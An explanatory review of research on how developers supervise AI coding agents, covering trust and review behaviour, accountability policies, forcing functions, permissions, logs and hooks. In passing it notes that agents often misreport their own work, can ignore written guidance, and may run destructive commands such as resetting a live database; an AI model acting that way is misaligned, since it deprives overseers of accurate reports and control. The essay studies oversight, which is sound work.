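The best evidence would combine developers' stated beliefs with records of their work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combines two years of activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. It examines productivity, code quality, editing, reuse and task switching, but not code review.

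### Handing over the whole task or working in steps

Beliefs and behaviour matched better in *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), which observed 19 developers working on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in projects they had contributed to before. They used the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, in early 2025. The developers and researchers all worked at Microsoft.

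Some developers gave the agent the entire issue and asked for a solution. Others split the issue into parts and moved on only when they were happy with the current part.

| | Whole issue at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Requests for code that included the developer's own expertise | 47% | 64% |
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |

Developers who worked step by step also read the project's existing code on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for everyone else. Kumar and colleagues argue that working in steps lets people catch mistakes earlier. A developer who receives a complete but faulty fix has to understand the whole fix before improving it.

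The reported success rates, 83% for the step-by-step developers and 38% for the others, don't quite fit the paper's other figures. The step-by-step developers worked on 18 of the 33 issues. If they had resolved 83% of those, too few of the 16 successes would remain for the others to reach 38%. The researchers presumably grouped the issues differently in different comparisons.

"Resolved" also means the developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix, perhaps after some final tests or configuration. Nobody checked for silent defects, so a developer who overlooked the fixed hour in the Madrid sales code would count as a success.

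The whole-issue approach may have done worse because the developers who used it knew the project less well. Knowing the code well could make someone more inclined to direct the agent closely and better at fixing the issue. Developers who had recently contributed more to a project included their own expertise in 70% of requests for code, compared with 48% for the rest. Harder tasks probably don't explain the difference. One developer said they hand over self-contained issues and give more guidance on complicated ones, which would leave the whole-issue group with the easier work.

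Kumar and colleagues don't report how thoroughly each group reviewed the agent's changes. Overall, developers followed the agent's work live after 84% of prompts, and after 23% of prompts they did no other checking. When the agent changed code, they read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. The three developers who had already used Cursor read diffs about as often as the others but read explanations about half as often. The explanation is probably the right one to skip, because agents often misreport their own work.

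In a questionnaire after the session, the developers said they saw the agent more as an assistant than a colleague, and more as a producer of content than a reviewer. They had behaved accordingly, testing or debugging by hand on 21 of the 33 issues but writing code by hand on only 14.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers' perceptions of the agent shaped their role. But the developers described the agent after working with it, so their role may instead have shaped their perceptions. People who have just spent an hour testing an agent's code will probably not describe it as a reviewer. The agent was also poor at debugging, so developers may have tested by hand because they had to.

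### Faster reviews, with or without agents

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which at first glance fits complacency research suggesting that people become less careful as they get used to a machine.

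But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories where agents weren't active, and their reviews changed in much the same way.

The method for comparing the two groups is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that adopted something and subtracts the change in a group that didn't. Here is an example with invented numbers for the share of reviews that approve a change without comment:

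| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories that adopted agents | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Repositories without agents | 42% | 53% | +11 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1 point |

The second row shows that 11 of the 12 points in the first row's rise would probably have come without agents, so agents had at most a small effect. Looking at the first row alone would make the whole rise seem to be their effect. The comparison assumes that the groups had been heading in the same direction, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. If careless teams had adopted agents just as their reviews were getting worse for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the decline to agents.

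Based on this comparison, Awan attributes the looser reviews to wider changes in software development. Two changes did seem to follow the arrival of agents. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved slightly on all three of the study's measures. Coding effort stayed about the same. The longer descriptions may not reflect much human effort, since AI tools can write them in seconds.

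The result is good evidence against the idea that reviewers stop paying attention once an agent joins their project. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI in general, because developers in the comparison repositories could still have been using chat assistants or working with agents elsewhere. If AI made reviewers everywhere more relaxed, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove part of the effect Awan was looking for.

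### The same data with a different comparison

*Habituation at the Gate* uses the same collection of agents' pull requests and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of the pull requests. The overall share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from about 1.0 per review in people's earliest reviews to about 0.8 in their latest.

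This study compared agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers' approval rate was 7 percentage points lower for agents' work than for people's. By June it was 10 points higher, partly because approvals of human work had fallen.

Awan asked whether code review changes more where agents are active, while *Habituation at the Gate* examines whether reviewers come to treat agents' code differently from people's. Reviewers could become easier on agents and harder on colleagues without changing their overall approval rate.

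The swing could also come from a change in the work being submitted. If agents took over the routine changes, people would submit mostly difficult ones, and approvals of human work would fall even if reviewers applied the same standards as before. The researchers also had no measure of whether agents' code improved. They found that approvals rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed but hardly rose with the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in agents' code. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, so their effects are hard to separate.

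Individual reviewers also varied a lot around the average. About 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

### Less review without a change of mind

Reviewers can also check less even when their beliefs about the agent haven't changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%.

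The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Suppose a reviewer comments on three pull requests and silently approves six, and later comments on three and silently approves twelve. The share with a comment falls from 33% to 20%, although the reviewer comments as often as before and may have the same opinion of the AI. Someone who saw only the percentages might mistake a heavier workload for growing trust.

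The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because a team must notice a problem before reversing a change, and nobody would notice the fixed hour until summer.

Agents do not always make reviews more lenient. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on data from 718 firms and found that after a firm adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same developers. Reviewers there seem to have examined some AI-written changes closely while a growing number of changes got no human review.

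Experienced Claude Code users show a similar mixture, approving more automatically but also interrupting more, as Wu and colleagues note.

### What changes developers' minds

None of these log studies asked people what they believed. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professionals in October 2024 and April 2025. They asked about worries and use of time, not trust, but the answers still show that views changed.

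In the full samples, the share of respondents whose main worry was the quality of AI code fell from 44% to 36%. The share who worried most about maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later, rose from 3% to 19%. Among people who answered both times, maintainability was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. This makes sense because a developer can see on the first day whether code runs but may need months to find out whether people can change it safely.

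Respondents also rated how AI had changed the time they spent on six activities, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging, then subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring. The difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53, so work had shifted towards checking. But none of the six activities changed significantly on its own, and ratings of time spent don't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

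As respondents gained experience over those six months, their tools also changed. The average number of AI tools they used rose from 1.9 to 2.9, and 82% changed their combination of tools. Some may have changed their views because they were using a different product.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured trust directly in 71 advanced computer science students, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot. The students answered the same questions before and after a lecture that included a small task with Copilot, and again after ten days of using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

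Students' trust in Copilot rose on average. Students said they trusted it more because they had seen it produce correct code, understood how it uses the surrounding project, and learned some basics of how language models work. Incorrect suggestions were one of the main reasons for trusting it less.

After the project, students trusted Copilot more, but they also stressed that it needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its work, and they saw more clearly why. Their increased trust was therefore not a sign of falling vigilance. They might trust Copilot to explain a file but not to change it, which would be a more specific kind of trust than they started with.

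The study had no comparison group, and the students' teacher had demonstrated Copilot successfully in the lecture, which may account for some of the early rise. Shah and colleagues also measured trust rather than behaviour, so the results don't show whether the students who emphasised checking checked more.

### Failing at something easy

Agents sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at hard ones. Most teams wouldn't trust a junior engineer who can't rename a variable to change the payment system. A developer who judges agents the same way would probably be especially alarmed when one fails at a simple task.

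*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this reaction on 577 American adults, who were not recruited as developers. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. The researchers randomized both the number of failures and whether they fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

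Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. If someone cares only about the expected money, a bid of $0.25 implies that they believe the tool will succeed half the time.

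| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People relied on the tool less when they had seen it fail more, but the effect was weak. The success rate they saw dropped by 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the rate implied by their bids dropped by only 12. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid could also reflect self-doubt or reluctance to make the effort.

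People bid about the same on average whether they had seen failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) or hard ones ($0.25). The researchers had predicted a larger gap, and this one could easily be chance (p = 0.161).

Difficulty did affect what people said on a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be. Failures on easy tasks lowered their ratings more than failures on hard ones. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.036 in a test for an effect in only one direction), but it agrees with two earlier studies, cited by Anthis and colleagues, in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy. Mistakes on easy tasks may lower people's opinion of an AI more than their use of it, which would be another gap between belief and behaviour.

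The experiment may have understated the effect, since even the "hard" diagrams had only seven boxes. It also measured willingness to use a tool rather than how closely people would check its output. A developer who sees an agent get a variable name wrong could keep using it as often but start reading every line.

### Which comes first

Anthis and colleagues controlled how many failures each person saw, but at work, developers see more failures when they check more carefully.

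Checking an agent's work less closely can lead a developer to trust it more, because she sees fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 changes wrong. A developer who reviews closely and catches eight of the mistakes would see a failure rate of 8%, while one who skims and catches two would see a rate of 2%. A survey would then find that the developer who trusts the agent more also checks less, and readers could wrongly conclude that her trust led her to skim.

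Her trust may then lead her to keep skimming, so trust and skimming can reinforce each other. This cycle breaks when a mistake shows up without her looking for it, as when the July sales total is wrong. It could also break if someone showed her what she had missed, which may be why Dissanayake's participants did better in their second round.

Experience can also produce both a developer's beliefs about an agent and the way she checks its output. A developer who has spent years fixing date code will distrust an agent's handling of time zones and will also know to test an order from July. Her distrust goes along with her success in finding errors, but a beginner with the same distrust would still not know what to test. The engineer who noticed the flaw in the profile code had this kind of specific knowledge.

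The effect of seen failures on reliance has the firmest support of these possibilities, because Anthis and colleagues assigned the failures at random, though to people who weren't reviewing code. The evidence that beliefs change checking is weaker and comes mostly from the managers at companies with AI on their organisation charts. Bappy's engineers show that a sensible belief can easily fail to affect the work. Beliefs probably have some effect on how carefully developers review an agent's output, but a correlation between what they call the agent and how carefully they review its output will usually exaggerate that effect.

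## Changing the description, the responsibility or the interface

The shop in Madrid could try to improve oversight of its agent in three ways. It could stop calling the agent "Alex" and teach developers how it fails. It could make one developer, Lucía, answer for every change the agent makes to the sales program. Or it could alter what she sees and does before she accepts a change, for instance by making her write down what the date code assumes. The evidence is strongest for changes to the interface and procedure, although most of it comes from outside code review.

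### Dropping the name and the job title

The argument for describing an agent as a plain tool is that people check work more carefully when it feels like their own. The best evidence, an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, found no effect on average. Even at companies with AI on the organisation chart, dropping the "AI employee" label would have raised the share of errors managers caught only from about 30% to 37%.

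Renaming an agent may also do little for developers who already know its work well. A team that stops comparing the agent to a junior developer could lose a useful reminder to check its work. Still, dropping a name takes almost no effort, and the managers were no more eager to adopt AI when it had a name.

### Teaching developers how agents fail

Training could tell developers what to look for, which a new name can't do. In Chen and colleagues' study, a short video about how language models work made members of the public less likely to go along with contradictory answers. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions performed, although practice could also explain the improvement.

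General awareness of the risks seems to have much less effect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. In the study by Bappy and colleagues, engineers left security out of their prompts just after discussing security risks. Bappy and colleagues attribute the problem more to the way companies design and adopt AI tools than to a lack of knowledge.

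Training might therefore work better if it taught a narrower skill. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that people need help recognising when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. In the sales program, this means noticing that a passing February test shows nothing about July. To test such training fairly, researchers could give one group feedback on the defects they missed and another the same practice without feedback, then count how many defects of a new kind each group finds.

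Lessons about how agents fail go out of date. Rates of shortcut-taking have changed a lot from one model to the next, so a developer who learned last year to look for special cases may now be looking for the wrong thing. By contrast, knowing where date-handling code tends to fail stays useful whichever agent wrote it.

### Naming one person who answers for the change

If Lucía alone is responsible for a change, she can't assume that somebody else has checked it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a particularly clear rule that assigns responsibility this way. Contributors sign their code with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line and requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI wrote, sign it and take full responsibility. Contributors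 should also add an "Assisted-by" tag, which credits the AI without making it responsible. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0.

Other projects are writing similar rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 43% of 281 AI policies make the human contributor accountable. About 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code. But most popular projects seem to have no AI policy. The researchers found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories.

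These rules are too new to have much of a track record. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed. Hora and colleagues classified what the policies require rather than what contributors do, so their figures don't measure whether the policies lead anyone to review more carefully.

The effect may be modest. Most developers already accept that they are accountable for an agent's mistakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about having to answer for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Yet 50% said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Making Lucía responsible doesn't give her the time or knowledge to find the fixed hour, and it may mainly determine who gets blamed in July.

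The rule should help more where people disagree about who should do the check. Respondents to LeadDev's survey, for example, disagreed about whether the person who requested an agent's change or the person who approved it was accountable. Naming someone beforehand would at least keep each from leaving the review to the other.

That works only if the wording is clear. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* found that many policies don't make clear whether contributors must review AI-assisted code and take responsibility for it. Even explicit disclosure rules often depend on vague words. One project asks contributors to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully", a word that honest contributors could easily interpret differently.

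Some projects also impose penalties. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half involved closing pull requests aggressively, and 21% involved banning or blocking users. The threat of a ban may influence contributors more than a statement about accountability does, but a company can't reasonably ban its own developers.

### Security instructions and warnings

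Password storage is convenient for testing interface changes because there are well-known right and wrong ways to do it. A secure program stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the original. MD5 is an old hashing method that attackers can now defeat quickly.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of them, the researchers supplied a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to suggest MD5. They tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on storing passwords.

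These measures made developers more aware of security, and Bappy and colleagues report that the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code in the experiment. But 32% of the people who received a warning still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and often said they were confident.

That figure alone doesn't show how much the warnings helped, which depends on how many people would have accepted the suggestion without one. But it does show that warnings have a limit. A developer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak has little knowledge of her own to help her choose between a warning and plausible code.

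A later experiment by members of the same group gives clearer effect sizes. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups. Half received one extra sentence: "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Half were also under instructions to use an AI tool of their choice. The researchers then scored the security of each program from 0 to 7. These are the average scores for the first version that people submitted:

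| | No security instruction | Security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to use AI | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Instruction to use AI | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Another measure of the effect is the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance that they score lower. For the security instruction, it was 0.53 without the instruction to use AI and 0.63 with it. Both are large effects for a one-sentence instruction.

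Of the 40 developers who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. But of the 40 who didn't receive it, only six hashed the passwords in their first submission.

Asking afterwards also worked. Forty-one people left passwords unprotected in their first version. When the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely, 35 submitted a new version. Most of the other six believed the passwords were already safe, although they had only encoded them in a format anyone can decode.

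The experiment measured the security of code that people wrote, not how many errors they caught in an agent's work. Current agents may also hash passwords without a reminder. The more basic problem is that the sentence worked by naming the requirement. Before a team can write "handle daylight saving time" in its instructions, it has to think of that requirement, which is the hard part.

### Committing to a judgment first

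A more general approach is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer, for example by making people record their own judgment before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, in one-off decisions, such steps have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have. The main evidence is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 people.

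Forcing functions don't always work. In a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three of them failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did particularly badly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who need the help most.

Code review is also a different kind of task, because a person can estimate a patient's risk before seeing the AI's estimate, but nobody will write a whole feature by hand to review an agent's code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a less demanding version, in which reviewers name the failure they expect before they see the test results. If Lucía had to list the orders most likely to end up in the wrong month, she might think of July before a passing test reassured her, but only if she knew that the clocks change.

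*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function can improve the average result in an experiment while experienced reviewers learn to fill the box with meaningless text. If a team adds the step but keeps an impossible deadline, reviewers may have less time for the changes that matter most.

### Questioning the plan

Agents often present a plan before they start, so people can question something shorter than the code. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI. One group had to identify the hidden assumptions in the AI's plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth saw the plan without questions. People saw the questions before they could review the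 AI's draft.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining these questions with what-if questions seemed to be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a team that chose its review form by developers' preference could easily pick the less effective one.

The assumption question fits the sales example well. The plan to "convert to local time" could rest on the assumption that Madrid is always one hour ahead of UTC, and someone who has to write that assumption down may notice that it's wrong. But even when a plan is good, the code can have defects that the plan doesn't show. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already assumed that an agent's work follows its plan, so a more prominent plan could give them another reason not to read the code.

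The evidence for showing the original prompt beside the code is weaker. Reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' study sometimes used the prompt, but the study didn't measure whether anyone found the faults.

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A long explanation of the date code probably wouldn't make checking easy enough, but a table of sample orders and the month assigned to each might.

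### The measured effects side by side

| Change | Outcome | Without it | With it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI tool" instead of "AI employee", at companies with AI on the chart | Errors managers caught | 30% | 37% | Wiles and colleagues |
| Seeing the results of earlier tasks | Silent defects fixed | 28% | 51% | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Security instruction, no instruction to use AI | Security score out of 7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | Yardim and colleagues |
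| Security instruction, with instruction to use AI | Security score out of 7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | Yardim and colleagues |
| Automatic check instead of a person answering prompts | Dangerous commands stopped | 14% | 89% | Anthropic |

These numbers are not comparable enough to rank the measures. The managers read budgets and job descriptions, Dissanayake's participants tested short functions, and a security score cannot be converted into errors caught. Anthropic's automatic check also replaced the human decision rather than improving it. The security instruction has the cleanest evidence of a large effect, but it covers only one requirement, which the researchers knew about in advance.

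### Limits, logs and undo

Some protections work whatever a developer believes about the agent. An agent without the password to the live order database can't use that password to reset the data, whether Lucía thinks of the agent as a tool, a colleague or magic.

One developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent's autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible". The researchers used these words to sort 175 answers about what would make developers give agents more freedom:

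- **Bounded (34%).** The agent has limited permissions and must stop at certain points. In Madrid, it could work on a copy of the order database.
- **Observable (35%).** The agent shows what it is doing and why, and keeps a log that people can read later.
- **Reversible (19%).** Developers can limit or undo the damage, for instance by going back to a saved version.

Reliability was still the most common request, at 66%. Among developers, 53% said they currently restrict agents' access, but only 20% said they log or audit agents' actions.

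The survey measured what developers want but didn't test whether it prevents harm. The argument for access rules and undo is strong for destructive commands and much weaker for silent defects. The fixed hour in the shop's date code breaks no access rule, and undo doesn't help until somebody notices a problem. In July, the shop can restore its old date code in a minute, but it can't take back a sales report that its accountant has already used.

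Logs have a similar weakness because somebody has to read and understand them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be practically impossible to answer.

Beliefs can still matter if developers set the agent's limits themselves, since someone who sees the agent as a colleague may give it the access they would give a colleague. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together, because autonomy varied so much between developers. They also suggest that agents show which files an action will change before taking it, but leave future studies to test whether this improves decisions.

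### Supervision as a series of stages

Limits matter most when nobody is watching, which is an ordinary part of working with an agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers then adapted a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had developed for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Their version has seven stages:

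1. **Plan.** The developer sets the goal, the limits and the criteria for success.
2. **Monitor.** She watches the agent work.
3. **Wait.** She does something else while it works.
4. **Review.** She compares the result with what she wanted.
5. **Teach.** She tells the agent what to correct.
6. **Manual fix.** She corrects the work herself.
7. **Update assets.** She records lessons in files, tests or rules for next time.

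Developers can alternate between the monitoring and waiting stages, and they return to review after either kind of correction. Sheridan's framework had no separate waiting stage, but these developers treated waiting as distinct. While waiting, some supervised other agents, and one watched YouTube.

The framework can help developers decide where to put a safeguard. A question about assumptions belongs in planning, limits on access protect the shop during waiting, and a named person can take charge of review. After the July error, Lucía could add a summer order to the tests, which would protect the shop even if every developer forgot the incident.

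Park and colleagues also applied the framework to 102 Reddit discussion threads. In these threads, developers put much of their effort into planning, handed some checks to other agents, and automated corrections they had made repeatedly. One developer preferred hooks, small programs that run at a set moment, because an agent can ignore written guidance but "a hook is code; it fires every time".

None of this shows that the practices work. The researchers selected threads with many examples of supervision, which probably over-represents people who enjoy designing such systems. They propose testing whether more planning reduces later correction and whether review by other agents improves the code.

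### What extra checking costs

Every added check takes time and attention, and AI doesn't necessarily free up enough of either. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. According to the paper, this was because they still had to understand the code but also had to manage the AI and compare its output with their own understanding.

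An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests the opposite. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's summary of the study, reports that AI reduced the workload of 60 people on three Python tasks and made them faster and more accurate. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the burden of checking partly explained the rise. The two results may differ because Fan's participants had to produce code, while the others had to understand it, which is closer to reviewing an agent's work.

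In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers who struggled more with approval requests and other interruptions were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was only 0.22 and can't show which one causes the other, but it is a reason not to assume that adding approval requests makes people more careful.

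Developers can also become more or less careful over time. One participant in the study by Vella and Blincoe recalled using AI "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

Developers may also get used to a review form, as they do to permission prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this problem "approval fatigue". Ghosh and colleagues note that the most effective forcing functions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues were often the ones people found frustrating. Developers therefore have a motive to get through them quickly.

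One remedy is to reserve extra checks for risky changes. Suppose Lucía reviews 40 pull requests a week and a form about assumptions takes five minutes. Filling it in every time would take her more than three hours a week, while using it only for the six riskiest would take half an hour. But somebody has to choose those six, and they might leave out a small change to a sales report that passes all its tests.
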